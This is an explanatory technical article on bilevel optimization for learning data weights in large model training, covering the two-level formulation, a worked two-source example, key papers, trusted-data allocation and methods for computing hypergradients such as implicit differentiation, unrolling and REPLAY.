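# Bilevel optimization for learning data weights in large model training

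## What it means to learn data weights

Learning data weights is a machine learning technique for deciding how much each part of a training set should count. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the data. A language model's loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next. Each adjustment uses the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A data weight is a non-negative number that scales how much an example, or a source of examples, contributes to the loss. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Bilevel methods instead learn the weights by checking how well the resulting model does on a small set of trusted data.

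Large language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a huge, general collection of web pages, code and books. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more specific set, such as example answers to users' requests. Data weights can be applied at either stage.

### Why data gets unequal weight

Unequal weights make sense when the training data differs from the data the model will be used on. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes two common cases from image recognition. Cheap annotation produces wrong labels, which a large network will fit along with the correct ones. Classes can also be imbalanced. Driving footage shows mostly ordinary vehicles, yet a self-driving car must recognise an ambulance with very high accuracy. Text collections have these problems and others. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists factual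 errors, near-duplicate passages, too little technical writing and text in less widely used languages, and language and facts that have become outdated since the text was collected.

Sometimes the training data is sound, but most of it is about something other than the model's intended use. *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (Grangier, Ablin and Hannun, 2023) describes a developer with a large generic dataset and a small specific one, where only the specific one resembles the intended use. The small dataset is not enough to train a large model alone, so the developer has to find out which of the generic data will help.

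In practice, people mostly set data weights by simple rules. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) lists two as widely used: giving every domain (web text, code, books and so on) the same weight, and weighting each domain by its size. The second is a common default in large-scale training. The Pile, a public collection of 22 text domains, came with proportions that its makers chose by judgement, according to *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023). Rules take little computation and are easy to explain, whereas training a model on each candidate mixture and keeping the best can take thousands of training runs.

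Hand-set rules are still the usual practice, but for domain proportions they are no longer the only one, even at large scale. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) lists several families of methods that predict good mixtures from smaller experiments, and *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a wider move towards estimating or optimising the proportions instead of fixing them when the corpus is built. According to *Olmix* (2026), the developers of the open language model Olmo 3 chose its mixtures with a fitted method throughout development.

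Many older rules for weighting single examples use the example's current loss, but they make opposite assumptions about what a high loss means. Rules designed for wrong labels give a high-loss example less weight because it may be mislabeled. Rules designed for rare classes give it more weight, since a high loss marks the examples the model has not learned well. Neither kind of rule works on a dataset with both problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that the weighting problem is ill-defined without an unbiased reference set, and that a small one is enough to guide training.

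### The two-level problem

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example or source $i$. The weighted training loss is

$$G(\theta, w) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weights sum to one because only their relative sizes matter. Doubling all of them does not change the best $\theta$. They are non-negative because a negative weight would train the model to do badly on an example, which tends to make training unstable.

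For any choice of weights, training yields a model $\theta^*(w)$, the parameters that minimise $G(\theta, w)$. A second function, $F(\theta)$, gives the model's loss on the validation set, the small trusted dataset. The two-level, or bilevel, problem is then

$$\min_w \; F(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_\theta G(\theta, w).$$

The inner loop is ordinary training on the weighted data. The outer loop changes the weights so as to lower $F$, which makes $F$ the outer objective. Judging the result fairly takes a further dataset, the test set, which neither loop touches. (Some papers call the validation set the target set or the meta-data, and a few call it the test set.)

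The data weights $w$ affect the validation loss $F$ only through training, so improving them requires knowing how the trained model would respond if they changed. The hypergradient is the derivative that captures this response, and most of the technical work on the subject concerns how to compute it without retraining the model for every small change in the weights. For a large neural network, many different parameter settings may also minimise $G$, so $\theta^*(w)$ may not be unique.

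Data weights are chosen at a second level, with a separate objective, because the training loss is a weighted average. Választing weights to minimise it would put all the weight on whatever is easiest to fit, whether or not it is useful. *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* (Pedregosa, 2016) describes a similar problem for regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. If the strength of the penalty were chosen to minimise the same loss as the parameters, the best strength would always be zero.

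### A two-source example

A model with a single parameter illustrates this. Source A has loss $(\theta - 0)^2/2$, so training on A alone gives $\theta = 0$. Source B has loss $(\theta - 10)^2/2$, so training on B alone gives $\theta = 10$. The developer wants a low value of the target loss $(\theta - 4)^2/2$, and a mixture of the two sources can reach its minimum at $\theta = 4$, while neither source alone does.

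Setting the gradient of the weighted loss to zero gives $w_A\,\theta + w_B(\theta - 10) = 0$. Since the weights sum to one, the trained model is $\theta^*(w) = 10\,w_B$. Equal weights give $\theta = 5$ and a target loss of 0.5. The target loss is zero when $10\,w_B = 4$, so the best weights are 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Trained $\theta$ | Weighted training loss | Target loss |
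|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

The training loss is lowest in the top and bottom rows, where the model fits one source perfectly and the target loss is highest. The best weights leave a training loss of 12, which is high but harmless. No choice of weights can move $\theta$ below 0 or above 10, because weighting only rebalances what the sources already contain.

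### The ideal weights when data is unlimited

Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, study an idealised case in which full probability distributions replace the finite datasets and the weight is a function of the example. They prove that an optimal weight is then the density ratio, which is how common an example is in the validation distribution divided by how common it is in the training distribution. If code makes up 10% of the training text and 30% of the validation text, each piece of code gets a weight of 3 and everything else gets 70/90, or about 0.78.

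To prove this, let $\tilde\theta$ be a model that minimises the validation loss, so no weighting can produce a model with a lower one. Multiplying the training distribution by the density ratio gives the validation distribution. The weighted training loss therefore equals the validation loss, and minimising it gives $\tilde\theta$ or another model with the same validation loss.

The two-source example is consistent with this. Suppose the target data were 60% A and 40% B. Its loss would be $0.6\,\theta^2/2 + 0.4\,(\theta-10)^2/2 = (\theta - 4)^2/2 + 12$, which is the target loss plus a constant, so both losses are minimized at the same $\theta$. If the training data has equal amounts of A and B, the density ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which rescale to the weights 0.6 and 0.4.

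The result holds only if training and validation use the same loss, the training distribution contains every kind of example found in the validation distribution, and both distributions are fully known. The second condition is needed because weighting cannot add missing examples, and the third is never met. In real datasets, most validation examples do not occur in the training set, so the ratio has no direct meaning for individual examples and has to be estimated, as in importance sampling. Bilevel optimisation avoids this estimation because it needs only losses. It can also take the particular model into account. As Grangier and colleagues point out, the weights must suit the model being trained, whereas a score for how closely a document resembles the target set ignores the model. Whether this is worth the extra computation is an empirical question. In their experiments, their method beat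 existing strategies in some cases but not in others.

### Early history

Learning data weights grew out of tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as its step size, that training itself does not adjust. Researchers were using gradients to tune regularisation settings by 1996, but in 2015 the standard methods still searched without gradients and could handle perhaps ten to twenty settings. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) tuned thousands at once. It computed exact gradients of the validation loss through an entire training run by running the training steps backwards instead of storing them all. Maclaurin and colleagues also treated the training data as a setting. Starting from blank images, they learned ten training pictures of digits, pixel by pixel, to reduce the loss on 10,000 validation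 images. They noted that the same gradients could be used to weight data.

Pedregosa showed a year later that the gradients don't have to be exact. His method updates the settings before the inner training has finished, and he proved that it still converges if the errors shrink fast enough. He tested it on small classical models with a well-behaved inner problem, so the proof is little evidence that it converges for deep networks.

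Learned weights for single examples followed in 2017 with *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues. They mislabeled half of 5,000 training images of handwritten digits, then learned one weight per image using 5,000 clean validation images. They dropped the images whose weight fell to zero and retrained on the rest plus the validation set. Test accuracy was about 90.1%, against 87.7% for a model trained on everything and 90.5% for one trained with full knowledge of which labels were wrong. The method achieved most of the possible gain, but it used a clean set as large as the mislabeled training set, which few projects have.

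Ren and colleagues applied the method to deep networks within a single training run. At each step, they measured how a trial update would change the validation loss and used the result to weight that batch of examples. This took about three times as much computation as normal training. With 40% of the labels in the image dataset CIFAR-10 flipped at random and 1,000 clean images for validation, they reached 86.9% accuracy, while a standard network fine-tuned on the same clean images reached 78.7%. However, random weights followed by the same fine-tuning reached 86.6%, so very little of the gain can have come from finding the bad labels. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights simply discourage the network from memorising. The learned weights had a larger advantage in a harder test, where all the wrong labels were for the same class. They reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random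 weights without fine-tuning.

*Deep Bilevel Learning* (Jenni and Favaro, 2018) weighted whole batches instead of single examples, according to how well each batch's gradient agreed with that of a held-out batch. The held-out batch came from the same noisy data, so the method needed no trusted set, and weights could be negative. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to compute an example's weight from its loss. As the loss rose, the learned weight increased when classes were imbalanced and decreased when labels were noisy, so the method recovered each of the two older, contradictory rules in the setting that suits it.

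Work on language models increased in 2023. Xie and colleagues used a 280-million-parameter model to set domain proportions for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, DoReMi, is related to the bilevel problem but is not an instance of it, because it guards against poor performance in the worst domain and has no target validation set. Grangier and colleagues applied the bilevel form to language-model pretraining. In the same year, Ivanova and Ablin observed that data reweighting was still "seldom used in practice", partly because nearly all the weight can end up on a handful of examples when weights and model train together.

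By 2026 the formulation had become standard in research papers. *Less is More* (2026) states it for pretraining domains such as Wikipedia and GitHub. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same form, with one weight per fine-tuning source. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses two sources, the answers that raters preferred and the answers they rejected, and the outer loop should learn to favour the preferred ones when fine-tuning a model of about a billion parameters. This setup is close to the two-source example above, but its scale is far smaller than that of a commercial pretraining run.

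### Two risks in the outer objective

The harder the outer loop works, the more depends on $F$, and $F$ can mislead in two ways.

One is sampling error. The validation set is small by design, so the weights can overfit to it. Maclaurin and colleagues warned of this in 2015 and suggested the size of the validation set as a rough guide to how many settings one can safely tune. Ren and colleagues saw a mild case. When no labels were wrong, their method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attributed to the bias of a small subsample. In the two-source example, a handful of validation points would put the minimum near 4 but not at it, so the outer loop would aim for the wrong value. More validation data reduces this error.

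The other risk is a wrong objective. *Less is More* describes the validation loss as a proxy for downstream capability, and a proxy can be wrong. If the validation data came from a population whose best $\theta$ is not 4, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The usual safeguard, a separate test set, does not help much either if it comes from the same source as the validation set. It can expose weights that overfit the validation sample, but weights fitted to the wrong objective will still score well on it.

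## Choosing what to weight and how to spend trusted data

Before running either loop, anyone learning data weights has to decide what each weight applies to and how to use the trusted data. Trusted data is usually scarce, and the model cannot train on examples reserved for the validation set.

### Four forms of weight

The most direct form gives each training example its own weight, as Ren and colleagues did for images. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use it in most of their experiments on reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. They start every weight at 1 and set any negative weight to zero. Their largest set of human preferences has 155,577 examples, so the outer loop has to set that many weights. This form can single out one bad example, but an example added later has no weight until someone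 runs the outer loop again.

*Less is More* gives each domain a weight instead. The weights sum to one, so $m$ domains have $m-1$ free numbers, which is 21 for the 22 domains of the Pile and one in the two-source example. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* enforces the sum with a softmax. The outer loop learns unrestricted numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and the weight of group $i$ is $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$, which is always positive. A new document takes the weight of its domain, so a document from a new domain has no weight. Du, Li and Yang (2026) object in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* that domain weights are too coarse, because good and bad documents in the same domain count equally.

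A third form computes the weight from the content of the example. Driss and colleagues use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, from a separate model that they leave unchanged. If $\phi(z_i)$ is the embedding of example $z_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \log\left(1 + e^{s_i}\right), \qquad s_i = a \cdot \phi(z_i) + b.$$

This function, the softplus, turns any score $s_i$ into a positive weight. Each of their examples has a prompt and two answers, and each of those three texts gets 1,536 numbers. That makes 4,608 coefficients in $a$ plus the constant $b$, or 4,609 free parameters however large the training set is. The chain rule gives their derivatives:

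$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}\,\phi(z_i).$$

The sum runs over all the examples, so a coefficient moves far only when many examples with similar embeddings push it the same way.

On about 45,000 human preferences, this map reached a test loss similar to that of per-example weights, with roughly a tenth as many free parameters. Driss and colleagues then applied the map unchanged to a dataset with about 3.5 times as many preferences. Reward models trained with the resulting weights still did better than those trained with equal weights.

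The fourth form replaces the linear map with a neural network. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network of 50 million parameters to score documents for pretraining, then uses a softmax to turn the scores in each training batch into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 in a batch of three become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights are relative, a batch of uniformly poor documents gets the same total weight as a batch of excellent ones. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) also weights documents within a batch, but keeps updating its scorer alongside the language model so that the weights can change as the model learns. Scorers can also be much smaller than DataRater's. The network in *Meta-Weight-Net*, which takes only an example's loss as input, has about 300 parameters.

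| Form | Free parameters | Example | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per example | One for each example | 155,577 (Driss and colleagues) | No |
| One per domain | One fewer than the domains | 21 (the Pile) | Only from known domains |
| Linear map from an embedding | Embedding length plus one | 4,609 (Driss and colleagues) | Yes |
| Neural scorer | Size of the network | 50 million (Calian and colleagues) | Yes in principle |

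### When a scorer fails on new data

A neural scorer can compute a weight for any document, but Du and colleagues found that one common way of training the scorer produces useless weights. This method uses two copies of the language model, one trained only on the training data and the other trained on the validation set as well. For each training example $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the first copy's loss minus the second's. A large $\Delta_i$ means that learning from the validation set made the example easier to predict, which suggests that the example resembles the validation data.

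The scorer is usually trained to maximise the weighted average of $\Delta_i$. An example then gains weight only if its $\Delta_i$ is above the current weighted average, which rises as the best examples gain weight. Eventually most weights approach zero and no longer separate useful examples from harmful ones. Du and colleagues instead train the scorer to predict $\Delta_i$ directly by minimising the squared error, so no example's target depends on the others.

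They tested both objectives on 2,575 maths problems mixed with 1,125 harmful examples, which should get the lowest weights. Random guessing would find about 30% of the harmful examples. With the usual objective, accuracy rose at first and then fell to about 60% on both training and new examples. With the squared error, it reached 98.6% on training examples and 98.0% on new ones. In a harder version, they added a clue that marked the harmful examples in training but was reversed in the new data. Late in training, the usual objective found 76% of the harmful training examples and only 32% of the new ones, compared with 99.6% and 85.0% for the squared error.

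The difference also appeared on realistic data. Du and colleagues trained scorers on 50,000 instruction examples and used them to select from all 197,000. Models fine-tuned on the selected data averaged 26.5 across a maths and a coding benchmark with the squared error, compared with 22.5 with the usual objective and 21.5 with random selection. The linear map of Driss and colleagues transferred without the squared error, but they computed hypergradients through training instead of using the weighted average of $\Delta_i$, so the two results are compatible.

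### Why the number of free weights matters

Each setting of the data weights produces a trained model, and the outer loop can only choose among those models. In the two-source example, they range from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 10$. Splitting each source into thousands of separately weighted examples would add little there, because the model has only one parameter. A language model has billions, so extra data weights give the outer loop many more directions to move the model. With enough data weights, the outer loop can probably overfit a small validation set.

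*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) tests an extreme case, learning a separate penalty strength for every parameter of an image classifier with 50 training images and 50 validation images. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the validation images but did much worse on the test set. One of the networks had more than 50 million learned penalties, according to *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024). An outer loop tuned these penalties on validation loss, the same way it would tune data weights.

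As Maclaurin and colleagues suggested, we should judge the number of learned parameters against the size of the validation set. Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each of 155,577 human preferences from 3,000 validation examples, or about 52 weights per example. The first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted. Their linear map had 4,609 parameters, which they learned from up to 6,796 validation examples. Calian and colleagues' scorer has 50 million parameters, but this is less of a concern because its validation data came from the same huge corpus as the training data and was therefore plentiful.

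Enlarging the validation set helps, but it takes data away from training. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared different splits of a fixed dataset and found that raising the validation share to 22.5%, with 67.5% for training and 10% for testing, significantly improved the results. The improvement appeared both with a few hyperparameters and with about as many hyperparameters as model parameters, so a small validation set can hurt even when there is little to tune.

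### Training on trusted data or reserving it

Instead of validating on trusted data, we could train on it. In the two-source example, the choice makes no difference. Suppose the trusted data is $n$ points scattered around 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Training on them sets $\theta$ to their average, and so does an outer loop that uses them to choose the weights. Either way, the expected target loss is $2/n$. That is 0.008 with 250 points but 0.5 with four, which is no better than equal weights.

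Training a model with many parameters directly on trusted data can teach it things that the other data lacks, but the model may also memorise the trusted set if it is small. Using the trusted set to learn weights only rebalances the training data, so the model can learn less from the set but also has less room to memorise it. Using the same examples for both training and validation would defeat the purpose, since the outer loop could lower the validation loss just by giving those examples all the weight.

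Fine-tuning directly on the trusted data is a strong alternative to using it to learn weights. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods for coping with bad labels, including Ren and colleagues' reweighting, on eight English-language datasets whose training labels came from error-prone sources such as keyword rules. All of these methods used a clean validation set, and fine-tuning on that set beat them in almost every case. With fewer than five clean examples per class, one of the best of these methods still did better, but ten to twenty were often enough for fine-tuning to catch up. Training on the bad labels and then on the clean ones matched or beat the more complicated methods, even when those were also fine-tuned on the clean data afterward. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' result that random weights followed by fine-tuning nearly matched their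 learned ones.

Driss and colleagues found a case where reserving some of the data helps. They had about 33,000 general human preferences and a budget of trusted preference pairs in science, maths and coding (STEM), up to 6,796 in all. They tried a quarter, half, three quarters and all of this budget, and spent it in three ways:

- All the pairs went into ordinary training, with no learned weights.
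- All the pairs went to the outer loop.
- The outer loop got 250 pairs and training got the rest.

The split gave the lowest test loss at every budget. Even at the smallest budget, about 1,700 pairs, it left roughly 85% for training. This fits the two-source example, where going from 250 to 500 validation points would improve the result by only 0.004. It also shows that the number of weights is only a rough guide to overfitting. If each example had its own weight, as in most of the paper's experiments, there were more than 130 weights per validation pair, yet the weights still improved the test loss.

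The experiment does not overturn the result of Zhu and colleagues. Driss and colleagues describe the all-training arm as ordinary training, while the strongest simple method in the earlier study kept the trusted data for a separate final stage. The tasks also differ. A model can learn to sort news by topic from a few dozen clean labels, but it probably can't learn to judge answers to technical questions from so few. Driss and colleagues report only the 250 split. That split is a reasonable starting point for a similar project, which should still compare it with fine-tuning on everything.

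### What the regression theorems prove

Driss and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to reserve trusted data. They study linear regression in which each input has two strong features and many weak ones. The features outnumber the source and trusted examples combined, so many linear models fit the data exactly, and the fitted model is the one with the smallest coefficients. In the main case, the correct label depends only on the first strong feature. About half the source labels are correct. The rest are too high or too low by $\delta$, depending on the sign of the second strong feature.

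One comparison is between two ways of using $n'$ trusted examples. The first is an oracle, an idealised procedure that tries every subset containing a fixed fraction $\alpha < 1/2$ of the source data and keeps the one whose fitted model has the lowest loss on the trusted examples. The second fits a model to all the source data, or to a random subset, and then fine-tunes it until it fits the trusted examples exactly.

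Fitting all the source data gives the second feature a false coefficient of about $0.4\,\delta$, and more source data only estimates this wrong value more precisely. Fine-tuning does not fully remove it, because the model can fit a few trusted examples partly by adjusting the coefficients of the weak features. The oracle can pick a subset with only correct labels. With at least four trusted examples, its expected error goes to zero as the source data grows, while the error after fine-tuning stays above

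$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\pi(1+n')^2}$$

for one standard choice of how strong the weak features are. The bound is about $0.0064\,\delta^2$ for four trusted examples and $0.0000025\,\delta^2$ for 250. The guaranteed advantage is therefore real but shrinks quickly as trusted data accumulates.

The oracle does not overfit, even though there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 40 examples out of 100. With enough weak features, the prediction error depends only on the two strong coefficients, so choosing a subset amounts to choosing a point in a plane, and a few trusted examples are enough for that.

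A further theorem shows that as the label errors grow without bound, the chance that the oracle selects only correct labels approaches a limit of at least $1 - e^{-2n(1/2-\alpha)^2}$, where $n$ is the number of source examples. Another shows that selection can still help when all the labels are correct but the trusted inputs are distributed differently from the source inputs. Driss and colleagues also prove that when all the labels are correct and the two input distributions are the same, the oracle does no better than fitting all the source examples and fine-tuning.

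None of this establishes that learned weights will beat fine-tuning in a neural network. As Driss and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems concern the best possible subset and do not show that a gradient method would find it. A neural network also learns its own features, so there is no reason to expect its errors to reduce to two coefficients. And the theorems compare using all the trusted data for selection with using all of it for fine-tuning, so they do not cover dividing it between the two, which worked best in the experiment.

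### Training on trusted data to score the rest

In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) briefly fine-tune a model on a trusted validation set and measure how much the loss changes on each candidate training example. This change is nearly the same quantity as Du and colleagues' $\Delta_i$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on example $x$ lowers the loss on example $z$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$, and swapping the two examples gives the same estimate. One can therefore train on the validation set once and check every candidate, instead of training on each candidate and checking the validation set.

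The experiments used 1,024 trusted examples and a pool of 36,864 candidates. In most cases, models trained on the selected examples had a lower test loss than models trained on examples chosen by earlier methods. The approximation holds only for small steps, and it scores each candidate separately, so it can miss redundancy among the chosen examples. In the main results, half of each selected set was chosen at random to keep it varied.

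### Choosing the validation examples

Without a separate trusted set, the developer has to take validation examples from the training data, and which examples are chosen affects the result. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, proposed MOLERE, which learns how to split the data. One network is trained to select a validation set on which the classifier does badly, while another is trained to weight the training data so that the classifier does better on that set. They prove that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, this amounts to finding the hardest fraction of the data and minimising the error there.

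They also tested a simpler version that trains an ordinary classifier first and ranks the examples by how confidently it gets them right. On the image dataset ImageNet, learned weights gave 83.2% accuracy with easy validation examples, 83.9% with random ones and 85.1% with hard ones. Ordinary training gave 84.1%, slightly better than learning weights with random validation examples.

Another of their experiments compared validating on hard data with training on it, using ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy on held-out renditions was 46.1% without using any renditions, 47.4% when some were added to the training set, and 49.1% when they were used for validation instead. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.8 points when the renditions were used for training and rose by half a point when they were used for validation.

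Choosing hard examples is risky when many labels are wrong, since an example may be hard only because its label is wrong. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy found that their simple ranking was not competitive under very heavy label noise. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) addresses this by repeatedly drawing the validation set from the training set, choosing examples that are both informative and probably clean. Keeping the validation candidates out of training lowered accuracy by about 2% on average, partly because it left less data to train on.

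### Separate sets for validation, checkpoints and testing

Besides the validation and test sets, Driss and colleagues hold back a checkpoint-selection set of 100 examples to decide which saved version of the model to keep. The three sets don't overlap. For STEM, the validation and test sets have 6,796 examples each. For a second target, difficult prompts that need specialist knowledge, the validation set has 3,000 examples and the test set has 547.

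The extra set matters because the outer loop fits the weights to the validation set, so validation loss can keep falling after test loss starts to rise. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set would solve that problem but make the reported result too optimistic. With 100 examples, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points for a model that is right about 70% of the time, though comparing checkpoints on the same examples cancels some of the noise. Driss and colleagues use the same 100 examples for the methods they compare, so the learned weights get no extra trusted data at this step.

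Small benchmarks are hard to divide this way. Du and colleagues used a coding benchmark with 164 problems. They took 16 to guide the selection and kept 148 for the test, so each test problem accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the score.

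## Computing how the weights affect the trained model

The outer loop needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to each data weight. The two main ways to compute it are implicit differentiation and unrolling. Implicit differentiation uses only the finished model and assumes that training has minimised the weighted loss. Unrolling applies the chain rule through the training steps.

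### Differentiating at the minimum

At a minimum of the weighted loss, the training gradients balance:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If $w_i$ rises slightly, example $i$ pulls harder, and $\theta^*$ moves until the gradients balance again. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta^*).$$

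The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for $d\theta^*/dw_i$ and applying the chain rule to the validation loss gives the hypergradient for example $i$:

$$\frac{dF}{dw_i} = -\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla F(\theta^*).$$

Training moves parameters against the gradient, so example $i$ pushes them in the direction $-\nabla \ell_i$. Multiplying this push by the inverse Hessian gives the movement of the trained parameters, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. The inner product of this movement with the validation gradient $\nabla F$ is the rate at which the validation loss changes with the example's weight. If it is negative, more weight on the example lowers the validation loss.

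In the two-source example, equal weights give $\theta = 5$. The validation gradient is $5 - 4 = 1$, and the training gradients are 5 for source A and −5 for source B. Both losses have a second derivative of 1 and the weights sum to one, so $H = 1$. The hypergradient is therefore $(-5, 5)$, and the outer loop moves weight from B to A.

The hypergradient's prediction is only accurate for small changes in the weights. It predicts that moving 0.01 of weight from B to A will lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.4, and retraining gives 0.405. For a move of 0.1, which is the right amount, it predicts a loss of −0.5, which is impossible. The outer loop therefore has to recompute the hypergradient as the weights change. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen et al., 2026) does this when choosing which robot demonstrations to collect. It averages the hypergradient over the demonstrations of each task, collects more of the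 most useful task, and then recomputes, because a task becomes less useful once the dataset covers it well.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The formula holds only at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse. Large networks usually have flat directions, and pretraining often stops when the compute budget runs out instead of at a minimum. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that implicit differentiation is not guaranteed to be correct for such models. It also works only for settings that appear in the training loss, such as data weights, so it can't be used for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

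Size is another problem. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. Software can still multiply $H$ by a vector without ever building the matrix, so practical methods look for the vector $x$ that satisfies $Hx = \nabla F$. One solution serves every example, because each hypergradient is then $-\nabla \ell_i \cdot x$. There are three common approximations:

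- Conjugate gradient improves a guess for $x$ step by step, with one Hessian-vector product per step. Stopping early saves computation but leaves an error.
- The Neumann series writes the inverse as $H^{-1} = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^j$ and keeps the first few terms. It converges if $\eta$ is small enough and all the curvatures are positive. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* used this method.
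- The identity approximation replaces $H^{-1}$ with a constant, which leaves the inner product of the two gradients and needs no second derivatives.

The identity approximation is exact in the two-source example, where $H = 1$, but it can get the sign wrong when curvatures differ. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The validation gradient is $(1, 1)$, and a training example has gradient $(1, -0.1)$. The identity approximation gives $-(1 - 0.1) = -0.9$, so it would increase the example's weight. The exact answer is $-(1 - 0.1/0.01) = 9$, so the weight should decrease, because the example does more harm in the flat direction than good in the steep one.

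### Differentiating through the training steps

Unrolling does not assume that training has reached a minimum. With ordinary gradient descent, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t).$$

Raising $w_i$ changes this step by $-\eta \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$ per unit of weight, and every later step passes the change along. Let $a_t$ be the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to $\theta_t$. At the end of training, $a_T = \nabla F(\theta_T)$. The earlier values follow by working backwards, with $H_t$ as the Hessian at step $t$:

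$$a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dw_i} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t) \cdot a_{t+1}.$$

The sum adds up the effects of example $i$ at each step on the final result. The same scheme works for optimisers such as Adam, which also keep running averages of past gradients, if $\theta_t$ stands for the full training state.

In the two-source example, suppose unrolling starts from the trained model at $\theta = 5$ with a step size of 0.1. The hypergradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ after one step, $(-0.95, 0.95)$ after two, and about $(-4.97, 4.97)$ after 50, approaching the implicit answer of $(-5, 5)$. More generally, unrolling $T$ steps from a minimum gives exactly the first $T$ terms of the Neumann series. A single step gives the identity approximation multiplied by $\eta$, so a very short horizon has the same weakness as that approximation.

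### Memory and computation

Working backwards requires the training states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order. The simplest solution is to record every intermediate result of training, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate would take terabytes even for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Step-wise differentiation saves only the state after each training step and recomputes the rest one step at a time. With Adam, each state has three numbers per parameter, or about 12 gigabytes for a billion parameters at 32-bit precision, so a run of 1,024 steps would still need about 12 terabytes.

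Another option is to carry the derivatives forward during training. This requires no saved states, but it needs an extra vector as large as the model for every data weight. That may be practical for a few domains, but not for the 155,577 separate weights that Driss and colleagues learned. Maclaurin and colleagues avoided saving states by running training backwards. Gradient descent without momentum cannot be reversed this way, and rounding errors cause problems even for methods that can be.

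Truncation takes much less compute because it unrolls only a short stretch of training and ignores any effect beyond that. Ren and colleagues, for example, unroll one step.

Engstrom and colleagues instead developed REPLAY, which computes the exact hypergradient while saving few states. It depends on training being repeatable, with the same data order and the same random choices. For 1,024 steps and a branching factor of $k = 32$, it works as follows:

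1. Train the model once to get the final state and its validation gradient.
2. Run training again, saving 32 evenly spaced states.
3. Rerun the last 32 steps from the nearest saved state, keeping every state, and differentiate backwards through them.
4. Delete those states and repeat with the preceding 32 steps, until reaching the start.

For longer runs or smaller $k$, REPLAY divides each segment again. In general, it stores about $k \log_k T$ states and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. The table compares the options for 1,024 steps, not counting differentiation itself.

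| Method | Saved states | Runs of training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | 1 | 1 | Assumes a well-behaved minimum |
| Step-wise unrolling | About 1,024 | 1 | Memory |
| Unrolling the last 8 steps | About 8 | 1 | Ignores earlier steps |
| REPLAY, $k = 32$ | About 64 | 3 | Repeated training |
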